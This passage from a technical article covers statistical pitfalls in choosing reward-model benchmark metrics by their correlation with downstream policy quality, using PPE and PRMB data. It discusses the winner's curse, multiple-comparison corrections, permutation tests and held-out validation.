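m_eff = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − r̄²)

For example, PPE's published accuracies on the five correctness tests have an average squared correlation of 0.26 between tests across the nine reward models, so they count as about four independent metrics. Accuracy on general knowledge and accuracy on science questions largely duplicate each other, with a correlation of 0.84. Accuracy on coding is almost unrelated to the other four.

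Nine reward models are too few to apply these formulas to the whole grid. A correlation matrix calculated from nine reward models has at most eight nonzero eigenvalues, however many metrics it covers, so the Galwey and Gao methods would return no more than 8 even for 74 unrelated metrics. Researchers can avoid this limit by computing the metrics for many more reward models, which requires no policy training.

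Overlap among predictors has to be extensive before it changes the maximum correlation much. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 predictors, first all independent and then with 500 of them correlating at 0.8 with one another. The distribution of the maximum was nearly the same in both cases, because the other 500 predictors were still independent and, as the table above shows, the highest chance correlation falls slowly as m shrinks.

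### The interval around 0.77

A confidence interval for a correlation uses a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Correlations can't exceed 1, so their sampling error is lopsided near the top of the scale. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the error becomes nearly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back to r gives the earlier interval of about 0.22 to 0.95.

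The standard error depends only on n, so the confidence interval is the same whether 0.77 was the only correlation or the best of 74. The interval is valid for a metric chosen before anyone saw the outcomes. For a metric chosen because it had the highest correlation, the interval is centred too high, and its lower end can be misleading even when the metric does predict something.

### When every metric has some predictive power

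Most candidate metrics probably have a positive true correlation with the outcome, because a reward model that prefers better answers on one test should tend to produce better policies. The winning metric's observed correlation still overstates its true correlation.

In this example, thirty metrics each have a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and are related to one another only through it. No metric is better than any other, so their observed ranking is due entirely to chance. The table gives the approximate median of the highest observed correlation.

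| Reward models | Winner of 30 worthless metrics | Winner of 30 metrics with a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

With nine reward models, a researcher would typically report a correlation of 0.88 for a metric whose true correlation is 0.5. The Fisher interval around 0.88 runs from 0.52 to 0.97, which excludes the true value. In this example, the nominal 95% interval for the selected metric misses the true value more than half the time. The result would also be significant by any usual standard, correctly, because the metric does predict the outcome. But the test only checks whether the correlation is above zero, not whether 0.88 is too high.

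Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision theorists have called it the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses it in online experiments where a company tests several versions of a page and keeps the best. The highest measured result is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value, because a version is more likely to come out on top when its noise is positive. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that the same bias arises when machine learning practitioners report the performance of whichever model did best, and proposes a correction that allows for any pattern of overlap among the candidates.

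Berman and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. Applied to metrics, they are:

- the selective winner's curse, which is the winner's observed correlation minus its own true correlation
- the global winner's curse, which is the winner's observed correlation minus the true correlation of the best metric
- regret, which is the best metric's true correlation minus the winner's true correlation

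Regret equals the selective curse minus the global curse. For instance, suppose one of the thirty metrics has a true correlation of 0.7 and the other 29 have 0.5. If one of the 29 has the highest observed correlation, 0.88, the selective curse is 0.38, the global curse is 0.18 and the regret is 0.20.

With nine reward models, the truly best metric would come first only about 15% of the time. It is more likely to come first than any single rival, but one of the other 29 metrics would usually beat it. With 50 reward models, it would come first about 60% of the time.

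Choosing the metric with the highest observed correlation can still be the right decision. Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues recommend taking the highest estimate to minimize regret. Without correction, however, that estimate was a poor guide to the winner's true value unless the candidates differed greatly. When the candidates were similar, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another. They also warn that removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. With nine reward models, the increase would be large, since each part of a split pool would contain only four or five.

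### The dispute over brain imaging

The best-known argument about selected correlations took place in neuroscience. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that correlated people's personality or emotions with their brain activity, some of which reported correlations as high as 0.96. The paper first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

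The reported correlations were puzzling because both measurements are noisy. Noise in either one lowers the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that isn't noise, and researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same thing twice. Vul and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for brain activity. They calculated that the highest correlation to expect between the two was 0.74, even if the underlying relationship was perfect, yet many published correlations were higher.

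To find out why, they sent out a survey about 55 articles and got answers about 53. A brain scan consists of tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. In 28 of the studies, the researchers had correlated every voxel's activity with the personality measure, selected the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues called this the nonindependence error. When they simulated it with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of random noise, the selected voxels showed a very high correlation and a convincing scatterplot.

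In another example, from outside neuroscience, they checked 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and kept those whose prices correlated most strongly with temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska. The prices of the selected set correlated with the temperatures at −0.87.

The replies disputed how much this mattered. Nichols and Poline called the argument overstated in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), and said that neuroimaging researchers already knew its main points. Lazar, in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), described the problem as a type of selection bias that was neither new nor specific to brain imaging. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager defended the studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain is a valid way to locate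 regions with a reliable correlation, and that Vul et al. had confused this search with the later, purely descriptive step of plotting the data.

This defence is partly right, because researchers who correct properly for the number of voxels can trust that the correlation isn't zero. But in their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues quoted studies that had treated the size of the correlation as a finding, including one in which a brain measure reportedly explained 74% of the variation, against 16% for a questionnaire. Researchers choosing reward model metrics face the same temptation, since the size of the correlation is usually the main result they report.

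Lieberman also objected, in Scientific American's *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, that few imaging studies have as few as 10 subjects. The average in the survey was 18. By the formula above, the best of 10,000 independent noise measurements typically reaches 0.92 with 10 subjects and 0.78 with 18, so the objection matters. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies with correlations of 0.8 had 12 subjects on average and never more than 16. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. The share of variation explained fell by about half, though one case isn't enough to establish the typical size of the bias.

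Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In his example, the true correlation is 0.4, and researchers test ten brain regions, chosen in advance, in 20 subjects. At a threshold of p < 0.005, only correlations above about 0.6 count as significant. Each region has a 13% chance of reaching this level, and the correlations that do average 0.69. The significant results are therefore far too high even though the researchers selected no voxels. He also cited a study of 14 people that found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a follow-up with 53 people that found −0.28.

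Yarkoni's argument applies directly to small pools of reward models. With nine reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at p < 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.4, every significant result will overstate it by at least 0.27, even if each team tests a single metric. Testing many metrics makes this worse. Fiedler later extended the argument to the selection of studies for publication, which filters results in the same way.

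Neuroimaging has since moved towards much larger samples. The Transmitter's *Power shortages dim results of many neuroimaging studies* describes an analysis that put the median sample at about 23 people and concluded that reproducible links between brain and behaviour require thousands. Reward model researchers probably don't need pools that large, because a reward model directly shapes the policy and the true correlations are therefore likely to be stronger than those between a brain region and a personality trait.

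### Noise in the outcomes

The reliability formula also applies to policy quality. Votes, test scores and ratings are samples, so a second round would give slightly different numbers. Even a metric that measured true policy quality perfectly would therefore correlate with the observed outcomes at no more than the square root of their reliability, which is less than 1.

The 95% intervals on the published Arena scores for PPE imply a standard error of about 4.7 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17. Voting noise thus accounts for about 7% of the variance, which puts the reliability at 0.93 and the ceiling at 0.96. By this estimate, voting noise barely limits the correlations in PPE.

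The estimate leaves out the randomness of training. Frick and colleagues compared one policy per reward model, and retraining a policy with a different random seed could have changed its score. If scores varied across such reruns with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), the reliability would fall to about 0.72 and the ceiling to about 0.85. Estimating the real standard deviation requires repeated training runs with the same reward model, as Shang and colleagues did.

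Noise also makes the winner less stable. It lowers every metric's expected correlation by the same proportion, which shrinks the gaps between good and mediocre metrics, but the sampling error from having few reward models stays about the same. In the earlier example with one metric at 0.7 and 29 at 0.5, an outcome reliability of 0.7 would reduce these correlations to 0.59 and 0.42. With nine reward models, the chance that the best metric wins would fall from about 15% to about 10%.

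All the metrics are compared with the same noisy outcomes, so a metric can also have the highest correlation because it happens to match the noise. For instance, a metric gets a slightly higher correlation if it puts PPE's bottom four policies in the observed order, though another week of votes could easily change that order. Repeating the analysis with resampled votes would show how often the top metric changes from noise in the votes alone, without training any more policies.

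Sometimes, however, a metric performs poorly because of its own errors rather than noise in the human judgments. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied how often automatic metrics disagree with human judges about which of two text-generating systems is better, using data from 261 translation systems and 17 summarization systems. BERTScore, a metric based on a language model, picked the wrong translation system in 10.2% of pairs, and noise in the human judgments accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of that. For summarization, the ROUGE metric was wrong in 29.6% of pairs, almost entirely because of its systematic bias.

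Wei and Jia also describe a case in which the human judges were probably wrong. In a yearly comparison of translation metrics, most metrics ranked two systems in the opposite order from the judges, and a second round of human evaluation matched the metrics' ranking. Both situations can occur with reward models, so researchers should estimate the noise in their outcomes before using it to explain a weak correlation.

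## Correcting for multiple comparisons

If a developer tests 20 independent metrics with no predictive value, the chance that at least one is significant at p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Correction procedures make the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. They differ in which kind of error they limit and how they treat overlapping metrics.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of comparisons. A developer who wants to recommend a single metric should control this rate, because one false positive can make the recommendation worthless.

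The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the metrics that pass. Controlling it suits a developer who screens 74 metrics for a shortlist, because if one in twenty on the shortlist turns out to be worthless, later tests can remove it. The correction limits the average share of false positives on the list, but that limit doesn't extend to whichever metric the developer then picks from it.

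If no metric has any predictive power, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal, because every metric that passes is a false positive. The two rates diverge when many metrics have some predictive power, which is probably the usual situation with reward models.

### Four procedures on one list

Suppose a developer tests seven metrics and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045, 0.300 and 0.700. Five of them are below 0.05 before any correction.

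The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.05/7 ≈ 0.0071, and only 0.001 is. Multiplying every p-value by seven and keeping the threshold at 0.05 is equivalent. The correction controls the family-wise error rate regardless of how the metrics overlap.

Holm's procedure has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never stricter. The developer sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.001 passes, 0.008 narrowly passes against 0.0083, and 0.012 fails against 0.010, so two metrics are significant. Holm offers no advantage for the winning metric, because the smallest p-value is still compared with the Bonferroni threshold.

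The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The developer again sorts the p-values and compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/7. The developer then finds the last p-value that is below its cutoff, and every metric up to that rank passes, even if it missed its own cutoff. Here the fourth p-value, 0.020, is below 0.029 and the fifth, 0.045, is above 0.036, so four metrics pass. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

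Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to any form of dependence by dividing each cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. That sum is 2.59 for seven comparisons and 4.89 for 74. In the example, only the p-value of 0.001 passes. For the top metric alone, this correction is stricter than Bonferroni, so it makes little sense for choosing a winner.

Adjusted p-values show the same results in a form that readers can compare directly with 0.05:

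| Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| 0.045 | 0.315 | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.163 |
| 0.300 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.908 |
| 0.700 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1 |

The choice of error rate can determine whether a published result is significant. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, tests all 36 pairwise correlations among three scores of its own and six existing benchmarks across 16 models. One of its scores, Recovery, correlated significantly with three of the six existing benchmarks. All three correlations remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did after Holm's.

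The other correlations explain much of this gap. At least 28 of the 36 passed Benjamini–Hochberg, and at rank 28 the cutoff is 0.05 × 28/36 ≈ 0.039, only slightly stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. Adding obviously effective metrics to a family therefore makes it easier for a doubtful one to pass, which is acceptable for a shortlist but not for a headline claim.

### A correlation of 0.77 after correction

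Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 for PPE. With nine reward models, that correlation has a two-sided p-value of about 0.015. The Bonferroni correction changes this p-value as follows:

| Comparisons | Adjusted p for r = 0.77 | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 74 | 1 | 0.91 |

The correlation would remain significant after correction for three comparisons but not for four. A one-sided test, which is fair if the researchers would have ignored a strong negative correlation, halves the unadjusted p-value. With seven comparisons, the adjusted value would then be 0.053, still just above the significance threshold.

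Accuracy on PPE's full preference set, which has a correlation of 0.71, does no better. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.23 after correcting for the seven metrics on that dataset. The other six metrics all have unadjusted p-values of at least 0.28.

More reward models would help a great deal. With 16, a correlation of 0.77 would be significant even after Bonferroni correction for 74 comparisons.

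Bonferroni is too strict here, because it ignores the heavy overlap among PPE's correlations. A better correction should account for it.

### Shuffling the outcomes

Shuffling the policies' scores across the reward models, which gave an effective number of comparisons earlier, also gives a corrected p-value directly. This p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest correlation is at least as high as the one the researcher found. The procedure is called the Westfall–Young method or the max-statistic permutation test.

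Four reward models have only 24 possible orders, so it's practical to go through all of them. In this invented example, rank 4 is the best.

| Reward model | Policy quality | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The three metrics' Spearman correlations with policy quality are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, so metric 1 has the highest. The next table sorts all 24 orders of the policy ranks by the largest of the three correlations each one produces. The observed order is 1324, which means that P has rank 1, Q rank 3, R rank 2 and S rank 4.

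| Largest correlation | Orders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1234, 1243, 3142 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1324, 1342, 2134, 2143, 3241, 4132 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4231 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1423, 1432, 2314, 2341, 3124, 4123 | 6 |
| 0.2 or less | 2413, 2431, 3214, 3412, 3421, 4213, 4312, 4321 | 8 |

In nine of the 24 orders, at least one metric has a correlation of 0.8 or higher, so the adjusted p-value is 9/24 = 0.375. Metric 1 alone reaches 0.8 in four orders (p = 4/24 ≈ 0.17), and a Bonferroni correction would triple that p-value to 0.50. The permutation result is lower because in three of the orders (1234, 1243 and 2143) two metrics reach 0.8, and Bonferroni counts those orders twice. The permutation test avoids more of this double counting when the metrics are more similar.

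Four reward models are too few for any metric to pass here. Even a perfect correlation would have an adjusted p-value of 3/24 = 0.125, since each of the three metrics perfectly matches exactly one of the 24 possible orders. Nine reward models have 362,880 orders, which a computer can check quickly, and for larger pools a few thousand random shuffles are enough. If the family mixes types of correlation coefficient, the researcher should record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest correlation.

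*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) gives an extreme example of how overlap between metrics loosens the correction. If the metrics fall into B blocks of perfect duplicates, the right threshold for each p-value is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/B), or roughly 0.05/B, however many metrics there are. For nine reward models and 74 metrics in ten such blocks, this lowers the required correlation from 0.91 to about 0.83.

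They prove that, as the number of tests grows, the permutation threshold approaches the best threshold available to someone who knew the true overlap in advance. The proof assumes many separate blocks of tests and very few real effects. These assumptions fit a genome search better than a set of reward model metrics, most of which probably predict something. The family-wise guarantee doesn't need them, so the test is still valid for reward models, though it may not be the most powerful.

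For PPE, the seven metrics on the full preference set have an average pairwise correlation of 0.69, after reversing the one metric where lower is better. The permutation p-value for accuracy should therefore lie between the uncorrected 0.033 and the Bonferroni-corrected 0.23.

### Reward models from the same developer

Shuffling is valid only if the reward models are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every assignment of policy scores to reward models is equally likely. Reward models from one developer often share training data, a base model and a training recipe, so their metric scores and their policies tend to be similar.

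Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank text from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. Two reward models built on the same base are therefore likely to share some of their errors.

PPE's pool includes two reward models from each of three families: Athene, InternLM2 and Skywork. The two Athene models have the highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Shuffling all nine scores usually separates models from the same family, so the Athene pair counts as two independent pieces of evidence when it may be closer to one. High correlations are then rarer among the shuffles than they would be if each family's scores moved together by chance, which makes the p-value too small. Without the two Athene models, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score falls from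 0.71 to 0.28. Some drop is normal after removing the top two of nine, but the size of this one shows how much the correlation depends on a single family.

Geneticists face the same problem when their samples include relatives. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* states that shuffling which ignores the dependence between individuals leads to invalid conclusions. The usual remedy, described in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, is to allow only shuffles that preserve the group structure, such as moving whole groups or shuffling within them. For PPE, a researcher could exchange the three pairs as units, swap the partners within each pair, and shuffle the three unrelated reward models among themselves. This leaves 3! × 2³ × 3! = 288 of the 362,880 possible orders.

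*Multi-level block permutation* reports that restricting the shuffles controls false positives even under strong dependence but loses some power, though it expects this loss to be quite small in large datasets. Pools of reward models are not large. The leaderboard of *PRMB*, the counselling benchmark, lists nine reward models that output a score, five from Skywork and three from InternLM2. Families of unequal size can't be swapped whole, so only shuffles within each family remain, and these make no use of differences between families.

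### Testing whether one metric beats another

A corrected p-value indicates whether a metric predicts policy quality at all. Papers often make the stronger claim that a new metric predicts it better than an old one. *PRMB*, for example, concludes that it is the more reliable predictor for this task because its correlation is 0.700 (p ≈ 0.036), against 0.633 (p ≈ 0.067) for RewardBench 2. Having one p-value below 0.05 and the other above it can't support that claim, which requires a test of the difference between the two correlations.

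The right test has to allow for the fact that both correlations come from the same reward models and the same outcomes. Williams' test does this. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two metrics' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ the correlation between the metrics themselves. Then

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4] )

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

and t follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. The more closely the metrics agree with each other, the smaller the difference the test can detect, because most of the luck of the pool affects both equally and cancels out.

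*PRMB* reports no test of the difference, and the result depends on how similarly the two benchmarks rank the reward models. Assuming a pool of nine, and treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones, Williams' test gives these values:

| Correlation between the two benchmarks | Two-sided p for 0.700 against 0.633 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 0.22 |

The last row is the most favourable case possible, in which the two rankings are identical except for one pair of neighbours. Even then, the difference is far from significant. When the benchmarks correlate at 0.80, Steiger's test, which first converts the correlations to Fisher's scale, gives 0.72, and a difference of this size would need about 180 reward models to reach significance.

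Even a significant difference would need careful interpretation, because the downstream measure in *PRMB* could favour it over a general benchmark for reasons unrelated to which one better identifies good counselling. The measure is how closely the selected responses resemble a reference counsellor's answer, averaged over four policy models, and *PRMB*'s own preferred responses are also counsellors' answers.

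Williams' test has long been used in machine translation. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Graham and Baldwin recommended it in 2014 because a correlation with human judgment was not enough to validate a metric. The survey also found that researchers still validate text metrics with different datasets, coefficients and significance tests, which makes the results hard to compare.

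Williams' test can also miss real differences between metrics when correlations are moderate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, compared the standard ROUGE metric with deliberately damaged versions that used only a random part of each summary. In 1,000 trials at each level of damage, on data from 16 summarization systems, the test almost never detected that the standard metric was better. They attribute this to the size of the correlations, which were around 0.6 for the standard metric. In a translation dataset where correlations averaged 0.9, 81 of 231 pairs of metrics differed significantly. When they shifted the average down to 0.6, only three did. Correlations for reward model metrics are often nearer 0.6 than 0.9, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two metrics are equally good.

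Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. Unlike the Westfall–Young method, it shuffles scores between the two metrics. The researcher puts both metrics on a common scale, then repeatedly swaps their scores at random and counts how often the resulting difference between the two correlations exceeds the observed one. If the metrics are equally good, the swaps should have no systematic effect.

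The simplest version for reward models swaps the two metrics' overall scores for each model with probability one half, so nine models allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of swaps. The version with the most power in the simulation swapped scores for individual summaries, and the equivalent here would be to swap scores for individual prompts. Swapping by prompt works for two ways of scoring the same responses, but not for two benchmarks with different prompts.

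How far the result generalizes also depends on what the researcher resamples. In a related experiment, Deutsch and colleagues split three datasets in half, calculated a 95% interval for a metric's correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. For system-level correlations, it did so 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they also resampled the systems. A reward model study that resamples only its prompts will probably also produce intervals that are too narrow.

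Comparing metrics in pairs also creates a new family of tests. Thirty metrics form 435 pairs, and testing the winner only against the runner-up doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher used the results to choose that pair. After testing all pairs of summarization metrics with a Bonferroni correction, Deutsch and colleagues found that only two metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, stood out in several settings. None of the others consistently beat every version of ROUGE.

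### Power and unreported attempts

Every correction makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a metric has a true correlation of 0.7 with policy quality and is tested on nine reward models. It has about a 60% chance of being significant if tested alone, under 30% after Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons, and about 6% after correction for 74. A developer who follows the strictest rule will discard nearly every good metric, so a non-significant result after correction is weak evidence against a metric. The permutation test reduces this loss of power, and fixing one primary metric in advance reduces it further.

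More precise metric scores can help a little. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) calculated metric scores on the full test set of over 11,000 documents, rather than the 100 that people had judged, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. Confidence intervals for the correlations shrank by 51% on average in one dataset and 16% in the other. But these intervals treat the set of systems as fixed, and reward model benchmarks usually have thousands of pairs already, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

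Correction also requires counting every comparison tried. If researchers tried 74 correlations and report seven, multiplying the p-values by seven looks rigorous but corrects too little. The permutation test has the same limitation, since it can only take the maximum over the metrics in the table.

### Correcting the size of the correlation

These procedures change the p-value but not the estimate, so a correlation of 0.77 is still reported as 0.77 and is as inflated as before. Statisticians have several partial remedies for this inflation, most of them from selective inference, the study of how to draw valid conclusions about something chosen by looking at the data.

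The simplest correction is to widen the confidence intervals until they are likely to contain the true correlations of all the metrics at once, and therefore the winner's too. For a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models, the uncorrected 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The Bonferroni correction widens it to between −0.08 and 0.97 for seven comparisons, and to between −0.35 and 0.98 for 74. These intervals are still centred on the inflated estimate, and they are wide because they have to cover every metric.

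Conditional methods estimate which true correlations are plausible for the winning metric, given that it came first. The result depends heavily on the runner-up. Suppose the winner has an observed correlation of 0.77, the runner-up has 0.30, and their errors are independent. Selection can have had little effect, and the conditional estimate is 0.75, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.95. If the runner-up has 0.70 instead, chance could easily have produced the narrow win. The best estimate falls to about 0.05, and the interval covers almost every possible value, from below −0.99 to 0.94. Conditional methods are therefore least informative when the top metrics have close observed correlations, which is common when candidate metrics resemble one another.

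Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the average of the group, more strongly when noise accounts for more of the differences between them. On Fisher's scale, the formula is

shrunk value = average + B × (observed value − average)

B = 1 − (variance expected from noise) / (observed variance)

with B set to zero if the result is negative. The seven metrics on PPE's full preference set have an average of 0.26 on this scale and a variance of 0.10. Noise alone would produce a variance of 1/(9 − 3) ≈ 0.17 if the metrics were independent. B is then zero, and accuracy's correlation shrinks from 0.71 all the way to the average of 0.26.

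But the metrics aren't independent. The chance makeup of the pool raises or lowers them together, so noise creates smaller differences between them. Allowing for their average correlation of 0.69 reduces the expected variance to about 0.05, which makes B roughly 0.49 and the shrunk correlation 0.51. Seven metrics are too few to estimate these variances well, so 0.51 is rough, though probably a better guess than 0.71. Shrinkage also can't remove chance error shared by all seven metrics, because that error shifts their average too.

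## Testing the chosen metric on held-out reward models

Shrinkage only estimates how far a metric's correlation would fall on other reward models. Researchers can measure the drop by testing the metric on held-out reward models, whose downstream outcomes played no part in choosing or designing it. Chance agreement with outcomes in the original pool doesn't carry over, so the new correlation is free of metric selection bias, as long as the researchers test only one metric and report the result whatever it is. The main obstacle is the compute needed to train a separate policy for each held-out reward model.

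### Why new prompts are not enough

Testing a chosen metric on fresh preference pairs, the usual kind of held-out data in machine learning, doesn't show whether the metric did well because of which reward models were in the pool. In the invented example with six reward models, another 10,000 pairs will barely change the accuracies, and the six policies will be the same. The correlation will therefore again be close to 0.71, even if accuracy did well because of which six reward models were in the pool.

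Collecting new votes on the same policies reduces voting noise, and retraining the policies with new random seeds reduces training noise. Both leave the pool of reward models unchanged.

New prompts protect against leakage. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their benchmark from unreleased user conversations and checked the prompts against twenty common tests, so that shared questions couldn't produce the correlation with test scores. Frick and colleagues point out that they can refresh PPE's human preference data with new votes at any time, but PPE's correlations would still come from nine reward models.

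### Four designs

Researchers can hold out reward models in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Random split of the pool | Close relatives can land on both sides |
| Leave one developer out | Each test covers only a few reward models |
| Cross-validation with the selection repeated in every fold | The researchers may have designed the candidate metrics after seeing all the outcomes |
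| Reward models trained after the metric is frozen | Slow and expensive |

In a random split, researchers choose the metric on some of the reward models and test it on the rest. This test is weaker when closely related models fall on both sides of the split. For example, the RewardBench 2 leaderboard lists both Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and its version 0.2, which score 75.8 and 75.3. If one version is used to choose the metric and the other to test it, the test is not fully independent of the selection.

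Leaving out one developer at a time keeps these related models together. Some reward models from different developers also share a base model. For example, OffsetBias and ArmoRM, both included in PPE, start from Llama 3 8B, so grouping by base model is a sensible second check.

Cross-validation holds out each group in turn, so every reward model is used both to choose the metric and to test the choice. Researchers have to repeat the whole selection each time, using only the remaining reward models. A common mistake is to choose the metric on the full pool and cross-validate only the last step, such as fitting a line from metric to outcome. The held-out reward models have then already influenced the choice. Done properly, cross-validation tests the selection procedure rather than a particular metric, because the chosen metric can differ between folds. If it does, the original metric's lead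 was probably fragile.

Freezing the metric means publishing its exact formula and code before anyone trains the reward models that will test it. No other design fully removes the influence of what the researchers already know. Someone who invents a metric after reading PPE's tables can't remove that influence by splitting PPE's nine reward models into selection and test sets. The drawback, besides cost, is that new reward models may differ from old ones, so a lower correlation could reflect either selection bias or that difference. Including some new reward models built with older recipes would help distinguish the two explanations.

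### Why a five–four split of nine says little

Suppose a team chooses the best of 30 metrics using five of nine reward models, then tests it on the other four. With five reward models, the best of 30 worthless independent metrics has a median correlation of 0.89, so the chosen metric will nearly always look excellent on those five, even if it is worthless.

The test on four reward models can't correct this. If a metric is unrelated to a normally distributed outcome, its correlation across four reward models is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Such a metric therefore has a 25% chance of reaching 0.5 and a 15% chance of reaching 0.7. It would also show a positive correlation half the time, compared with about 90% of the time for a metric with a true correlation of 0.7.

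Statistical significance is hard to reach with only four reward models. A Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which happens about one time in six if the true correlation is 0.7. A Spearman correlation can't be significant in the same test, since even a perfect match has a p-value of 2/24 ≈ 0.083. An observed correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.99.

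There are also 126 ways to split nine reward models into five and four, and a team that tries several splits creates a new family of comparisons. With a pool this small, it makes more sense to use all nine for selection and spend money on new reward models for testing. A team needs about 14 held-out reward models to detect a true correlation of 0.7 with 80% probability, and about 29 to detect a true correlation of 0.5.

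### PPE with one developer left out

PPE's published tables contain enough data to try cross-validation by developer. The nine reward models come from six developers, and the calculation below leaves out one developer's reward models at a time. It uses the remaining reward models to pick the best of the seven metrics on the full preference set and to fit a straight line from that metric to the Arena scores. The line then predicts the scores of the policies corresponding to the left-out reward models.

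Accuracy wins the selection in all six rounds, so the choice doesn't depend on any single developer. The size of its correlation does.

| Held-out reward model | Correlation for accuracy among the other developers' models | Predicted Arena score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.28 | 1196 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.28 | 1192 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.75 | 1194 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.75 | 1190 | 1173 |
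| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 1197 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 0.73 | 1171 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.82 | 1177 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 1187 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.68 | 1184 | 1172 |

The root-mean-square error of these predictions is 15.5 points, against 19.8 for guessing the average score of the other developers' policies. Predicting from accuracy thus reduces the squared error by about 38%, somewhat less than the 50% expected from the full-pool correlation of 0.71. All of this improvement comes from the two Athene models and Skywork-Gemma. For the other six reward models together, guessing the average would have worked slightly better.

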